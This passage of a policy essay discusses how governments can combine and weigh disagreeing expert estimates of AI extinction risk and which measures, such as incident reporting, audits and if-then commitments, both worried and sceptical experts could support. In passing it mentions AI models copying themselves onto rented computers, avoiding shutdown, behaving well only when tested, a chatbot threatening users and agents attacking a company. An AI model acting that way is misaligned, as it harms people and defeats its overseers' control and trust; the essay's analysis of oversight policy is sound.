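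Academics without company jobs are better evidence against the advertising charge, but they aren't all independent of the donors. Open Philanthropy helped to pay for the research centre that Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016, and for a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio started in 2025. Both men were warning about AI before those grants, Russell since at least 2014 and Bengio since 2023, after decades in a field where most people dismissed the danger. The grants can't be why they started to worry, though the donors may have made them more influential.

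## How can policy use expert opinion when experts disagree?

Accounting for experts' financial interests and loyalties may change how much a government trusts each of them, but it won't make them agree. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%, while a quarter put it at 12% or more and another quarter at 0.25% or less. Officials who want to use such opinions need a way to combine them or to plan without a single figure.

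### Averaging the estimates

Suppose three experts give those figures of 12%, 3% and 0.25%. Their arithmetic mean is (12 + 3 + 0.25) / 3, or about 5.1%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. An event with probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), so the three estimates become odds of 0.136, 0.0309 and 0.00251. Multiplying these and taking the cube root gives 0.0219, which converts back to a probability of 0.0219 / 1.0219, or about 2.1%.

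The costly policy in the earlier break-even example was worth its price only if the risk was above 2.5%. The arithmetic mean of the experts' estimates is above that threshold and the geometric mean of the same estimates is below it, so whether the policy passes depends on which average is used.

High answers dominate the arithmetic mean. If the most worried expert said 60% instead of 12%, the arithmetic mean would rise to 21%, while the geometric mean of odds would rise only to 4.7%. Very low answers have more effect on the geometric mean. If the sceptic said 0.00025% instead of 0.25%, the arithmetic mean would barely move, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.2%. A single answer of 0% would make the geometric mean zero, whatever everyone else said.

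The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes somebody who knows nothing about a subject and hears two experts' probability estimates, 10% and 1%. The ordinary average is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If one of the experts is right and the listener can't tell which, the ordinary average is the correct answer.

Averaging the experts' probabilities also gives consistent results when experts divide a risk into causes. Suppose one expert puts the probability of extinction at 9% through misuse and 1% through loss of control, and another gives the reverse. The average is 5% for each cause, which adds up to the 10% total that both experts gave. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3.1% for each cause, which adds up to about 6.1% before rounding.

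The geometric method has done better on ordinary forecasting questions. *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) found that averaging log odds, then moving the result further from 50%, beat simple averaging on geopolitical questions. This adjustment makes sense when forecasters give cautious estimates because each has only part of the evidence. Raising the pooled odds to the power of 1.5 would cut the 2.1% estimate to about 0.3%. But experts on extinction have mostly read the same arguments, so there is little reason to think their combined evidence justifies a more extreme estimate.

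Different formulas can combine the same three opinions, accurately reported, into 5.1%, 3%, 2.1% or 0.3%. A government that wants a pooled figure should choose the formula before it sees the experts' answers, and publish the individual answers too.

### Weighting experts by their performance

All these formulas give a careless expert as much weight as a careful one. Structured elicitation, a formal procedure for collecting, testing and combining expert judgments, can correct this. The best-known version is the mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model, in which experts answer both the questions a government cares about and test questions whose answers the analysts already know or will soon learn.

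For each unknown quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which the truth should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, in the expert's view. The truth should then fall between the low and high values nine times in ten. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, calculate that an accurate expert would still miss on three or more of ten test questions about 7% of the time, so three misses could be bad luck. The chance of five or more misses is only 0.2%.

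The full score also checks which side of the middle value the truth falls on. The three values divide the possible answers into four bins, with expected shares p of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If s is the share of true answers that landed in each bin and N is the number of test questions, the analyst calculates

T = 2N × the sum of s ln(s/p) over the four bins.

The expert's accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. With 20 questions, the ideal counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1, which give a T of 0 and a score of 1. Counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4 give a T of about 12.4 and a score of about 0.006.

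Wide ranges are easy to get right but not very useful, so a second score, for information, rewards narrow ones. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and can give no weight to anyone whose accuracy falls below a cut-off. Information scores usually differ between experts by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores can differ by factors of thousands, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor accuracy. For example, an expert with accuracy 0.5 and information 1 would get about 97% of the weight when paired with one with accuracy 0.006 and information 3.

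The results support testing experts. Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies between 2006 and 2015 were statistically accurate. In an older set of studies, weighting experts by Cooke's method beat weighting them equally in 44 of 45 cases. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison used Cooke's own measure of success and the same questions that had been used to set the weights.

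A fairer test sets the weights with some of the questions and checks them on the rest. Colson and Cooke ran this test on 33 studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Cooke's weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 26 of the studies, compared with 32 when they used the same questions for both steps. Forecasts with Cooke's weights were much more informative than equally weighted ones, but somewhat less accurate.

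Cooke's Classical Model needs enough test questions, probably more than ten according to an estimate cited in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), and the questions have to be independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) estimated that the 18 to 21 questions in each of three social science studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In its simulations, a test meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% when the questions shared a common cause.

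### The shortage of test questions about AI

Good test questions resemble the real ones. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* used past changes in food prices to test experts who were predicting future changes. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes the ideal question as one whose answer is unknown when the experts reply but becomes known later.

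There are plenty of test questions about AI capabilities, such as next year's benchmark scores, and some about harm. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) tested security experts by asking how many new types of ransomware had appeared in the past year. An expert who knows that may well be good at predicting next year's attacks, but the answer is weak evidence of their skill at predicting human extinction. Saeri and colleagues found that their Delphi panel disagreed more about risks with no historical base rate. Benchmark questions also aren't independent, as the 2022 tournament showed, so one surprise release could make an otherwise careful expert fail most of them.

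Colson and Cooke think expert judgment is best suited to things that researchers could measure in theory but not in practice, such as how poisonous a new substance is to humans. They add that predictive expertise may not exist when the outcome depends heavily on behaviour. An AI catastrophe would depend on what companies, governments and perhaps the AI itself did.

Twenty-two specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and risk analysis discussed this problem at a workshop. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) states that nobody can show a risk model is valid until they have compared it with outcomes, but people build these models so that they don't have to wait for those outcomes.

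The workshop's partial solution was to test pieces of a model. Analysts can break a cyberattack into steps, ask experts how much AI would help with each one, and run trials of some of them, much as Active Site did with its novices and viruses. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) have experts give a best guess and a range for each step, discuss their reasons, and then revise their answers.

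Asking experts structured questions can reveal some mistakes even when nobody knows the right answer. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett, Murray and colleagues noticed that one expert had given a figure three times lower than the starting value, apparently without looking at it. Another gave the same answer for easy and hard tasks. A survey that asked only for a p(doom) would not have revealed either mistake.

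But breaking a risk into steps can hide a mistake. If an attack has five steps and each has a 50% chance of success, multiplying those chances gives the attack about a 3% chance of success. If the same AI ability decides whether all five steps succeed, the chance is 50%. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models treat the steps as independent, usually without good reason. Modelling the connections is hard because the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 10 among five quantities to 45 among ten.

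One recommendation is to use several models with different assumptions. Two models might give very different estimates of the expected damage, yet one safeguard might prevent more damage than another in both. That would be enough to decide which safeguard to fund first, but not whether the best one is worth its cost. The shared result would be less reassuring if both models had left out the same danger.

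### Separating ignorance from evidence

An expert with strong evidence for a 25% risk and one who is guessing can both answer "25%". In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, who co-wrote the workshop report, proposes a way to tell them apart. Lohn asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Their best estimate of the chance of rolling a star might be 1/3, the share among the sides they have seen. But they have evidence of a star on only one of the six sides, and up to four could have one.

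Lohn calls 1/6 the Belief in a star, which is the strength of the evidence for it. He calls 4/6 the Plausibility, which is whatever the evidence doesn't rule out. He would describe an expert's view of catastrophe with three numbers that add up to one: C for the evidence that it will happen, N for the evidence that it won't, and I for ignorance. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is C / (C + N).

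This could change what a disagreement seems to be about. Before their discussions, the worried group in the adversarial collaboration put the risk at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both could have the same Belief:

- The sceptics might have C = 0.0005, N = 0.4995 and I = 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.1%.
- The worried group might have C = 0.0005, N = 0.0015 and I = 0.998, which gives 25%.

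In that case they would disagree only about how much evidence there is *against* catastrophe. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups thought this, since nobody asked them, and he suspects from their arguments that their Beliefs did differ. He recommends asking for a probability, then asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

Those are good questions for a legislator to ask at a hearing, but the mathematics that follows is less helpful. Lohn combines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The result depends on how the analyst treats the remaining 85% and 80%, and which of two standard rules the analyst uses when the experts conflict.

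| Treatment of the remainder | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ignorance, either rule | 32% | 100% |
| All evidence against, Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| All evidence against, Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |

These answers vary more than the pooled averages did. Lohn admits that the rules can produce paradoxes, and that experts may be worse at judging Belief than probability because they have had less practice. An official also can't tell what to do from a wide gap between Belief and Plausibility. With the worried group's numbers above, Belief is 0.05% and Plausibility is 99.85%, so the costly policy's threshold of 2.5% falls between them. The official would know that the evidence doesn't settle the matter, which is useful, but would still have to decide.

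### Planning by what a government must be able to do

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) try to avoid ranking risks by likelihood. Influenza topped Britain's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but plans built around it did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. Britain's national risk assessment also leaves out new risks more than two years away.

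A planner can ask what the government would have to do if a crisis happened today, rather than how likely one is. If an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, for example, somebody would have to notice, and a particular agency would have to take charge and have the legal power to make the computers' owner shut them down. If no agency has that power, the planner can identify the gap without a forecast.

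Mengesha and colleagues apply this to four threats: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each threat, they choose varied scenarios, such as intended and unintended versions. They ask whether each government capability would apply, whether officials could use it in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work and what side effects it would have. A government can then choose capabilities by a rule, such as favouring those that help in many scenarios without backfiring.

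In their pilot, the abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. They ranked much lower under a rule that counted only actions able to stop a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model already in use qualified in 32%. The ranking is tentative because the researchers did the rating themselves, covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and rated none more than twice.

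Capability-based planning moves some of the disagreement into the choice of scenarios. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that American emergency planners once used were terrorist attacks, which skewed their list of capabilities towards terrorism. Counting every scenario equally isn't neutral either, because it gives a far-fetched scenario as much influence as a likely one. A government that can't afford every capability will eventually have to consider how likely each scenario is. The method works best for things that are useful in many emergencies, such as clear legal authority and trained staff. It can't be used to determine whether the benefits of halting frontier training would outweigh the harms.

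### Advice without recommendations

The political scientist Roger Pielke set out four roles for scientists in *The Honest Broker* (2007). A pure scientist publishes findings without considering their use. A science arbiter answers factual questions from officials. An issue advocate argues for one policy. An honest broker explains a range of policies and their likely effects but leaves the choice to others. Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to "stealth" advocates, who claim that the science requires the policy they prefer.

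By this standard, Coxon was an open advocate when he suggested a temporary ban. An expert who tells legislators that a 10% risk *means* they must stop training is doing what Pielke objects to, because the number doesn't include the downsides of stopping or anyone's view of whether they are worth accepting.

The International AI Safety Report is one of two international projects that try to keep assessment separate from recommendation. Governments commissioned it after the first AI safety summit in 2023. Bengio chairs it, about a hundred experts contribute, and the second full edition came out in February 2026. The report can describe what AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how well particular safeguards work, but it doesn't recommend laws.

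The UN General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. They must write a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the Assembly wanted the first in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva in July 2026. The panel may compare the evidence on different safeguards, but it may not tell governments which ones to require. Its mandate also excludes military AI, so it can't assess the danger that worries Landau-Taylor most, a government project to build superintelligence for war.

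Both bodies are closer to Pielke's science arbiter than to his honest broker. They can tell a legislator how reliable a test for dangerous abilities is, but not how a licence, a reporting duty and a six-month halt would compare. An honest broker would make that comparison, which would require lawyers and economists as well as AI researchers.

The separation also depends on people keeping their roles apart. Bengio signed the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence while chairing a report that doesn't make recommendations. He did it openly, which Pielke would accept, but a reader who dislikes the ban may trust the report less.

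Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop liked the idea of a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews many independent climate models, but also discussed its weaknesses. The IPCC works by consensus, so governments that prefer low estimates can put pressure on it, and according to the workshop report, its projections have tended to understate how fast the climate would change. An AI panel could face similar pressure from companies and from countries that want to win the AI race. A smaller expert body could work faster, but governments left out of it might not trust the results.

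### Who has to prove what

The 2025 International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, their rules may turn out to be unnecessary or useless. If they wait for strong evidence, it may arrive too late. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that demanding strong evidence first has often served the industries that a rule would affect. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action".

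They also argue that the existing evidence is biased towards what is easy to measure and what companies choose to reveal. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a full account of what went wrong. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, because a worried engineer's email can help the other side in court. Unless the law requires records, policymakers who wait for evidence are partly waiting for companies to collect evidence that could be used against them.

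The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody has evidence about extinction from AI comparable to the evidence the tobacco industry denied. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had reviewed thousands of studies and concluded that smoking caused lung cancer. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the warnings were right, whereas the biologists at Asilomar sincerely warned of a danger that never appeared.

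On the other side, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the 17 authors had ties to AI companies that the article didn't disclose. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't refute the argument. A rule that costs billions or closes a line of research harms people if the danger isn't real, and somebody can imagine a disaster for almost any technology.

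The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly discussing different kinds of rules. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do (like banning an ingredient), from process regulation, which governs how they do it (like requiring a nutrition label). They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because registering models and reporting risks would produce the missing evidence. Their list of 15 process measures includes security documents, shutdown plans and reports on how people use a model after its release.

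Critics could reply that these rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if legislators found the information persuasive. That is a little too optimistic, because an agency created to collect reports may look for more to do, and companies will pay for the paperwork even if no stricter rules follow. Still, anyone who demands evidence before acting will find it hard to justify opposing cheap ways of getting it. The remaining disagreement is about halts, licences and bans, for which Bommasani and colleagues would want much stronger evidence than anyone has now.

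### Incident reporting under two sets of assumptions

Incident reporting, one of the 15 measures, would require developers to tell the government when a model caused serious harm or escaped its limits, as some already must in California. Policymakers can test the idea against both final medians from the adversarial collaboration, 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics.

Suppose a US reporting system costs $1 billion over ten years and removes only a thousandth of the risk. Both figures are guesses. If a catastrophe killed all 340 million Americans, the loss would be $3.4 quadrillion, counting only those deaths and valuing each life at $10 million. The table assumes that every existential catastrophe kills everyone, and it also includes someone who puts the risk at one in a million.

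| | Risk before | Risk after | Value of the reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worried group | 20% | 19.98% | $680 billion |
| Sceptics | 0.12% | 0.1199% | $4.1 billion |
| One in a million | 0.0001% | 0.0000999% | $3.4 million |

The system is worth its cost to both groups, but these grounds alone don't justify it for the third person. That person could still support it to prevent ordinary harm. California's SB 53 counts an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Preventing one event with that much damage in ten years would cover the system's cost.

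Side effects could undo this agreement. If publishing the details of an attack had a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, the break-even risk would rise from about 0.03% to 0.13%, slightly above the sceptics' figure. The workshop participants suggested giving full details only to trusted bodies and publishing the general lessons. They also liked the American system for pilots and other aviation workers to report safety problems to NASA rather than to the regulator, because people are more willing to report to someone who can't punish them.

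The table also shows why reporting can't satisfy the worried group, which it leaves with a risk of 19.98%. A company can't report what it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI didn't realise at first that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Reports are most useful when the first failures are small, so someone who expects the first serious failure to be uncontrollable will think reports come too late.

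### Other measures that both sides could support

Outside audits appeal to sceptics because auditors can expose exaggerated claims about a model's abilities as well as hidden dangers. The workshop participants thought no organisation should advise a developer and then audit the same work, and the workshop report suggests assigning auditors at random. But even an honest auditor can only report what the tests reveal, so a pass will do little to reassure worried experts who think a capable model could recognise a test and behave well during it.

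Whistleblower protection is also cheap. Few employees could afford the financial loss that Kokotajlo risked when he left OpenAI. Casper and colleagues want protection for people who report violations of AI rules. But a law limited to violations may not protect someone who reports a dangerous experiment that breaks no rule.

If-then commitments, like those some AI companies made in 2023 and 2024, come closest to giving each side what it wants. A developer or government commits in advance to stop training or strengthen safeguards if a test gives a certain result. The test could be whether an AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down, which was the adversarial collaboration's best crux.

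A sceptic who is confident that this won't happen should expect the promise to cost little. If halting would cost 0.5% of L, the loss from a catastrophe, and the sceptic gives the trigger a 2% chance, the expected cost is 0.01% of L, the same as the cheap policy in the earlier example. The sceptic would still need to trust the test not to give false alarms. Mengesha and colleagues add that developers set different thresholds and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm when a model has crossed one. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to halt, which suggests that the promise would have to be law and that someone other than the developer would have to run the test.

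Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject using extinction probabilities for policy, propose another list of measures in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly. They want governments to aim for resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong, rather than try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Their measures include early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and helping defenders, such as software companies, use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do.

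Much of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would be sensible even if they are wrong about the speed of change. Screening orders for genetic material could stop someone who used AI to design a virus, whether the model was slightly or vastly better than today's. But they also favour open models, which they think spread the means of defence and avoid reliance on a few companies. Bad actors could download these models too, and a developer can't recall a model once people have copies. A worried expert would therefore accept the warning systems but reject the open release of the most capable models.

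Resilience also depends on a society being able to recover and learn from its mistakes. It can do so after most cyberattacks and perhaps after a limited epidemic, but not after extinction or a permanent loss of control. Somebody who puts the probability of those outcomes at 20% could support every measure here and still want a halt. Most sceptics would consider a probability of 0.12% far too small to justify one.
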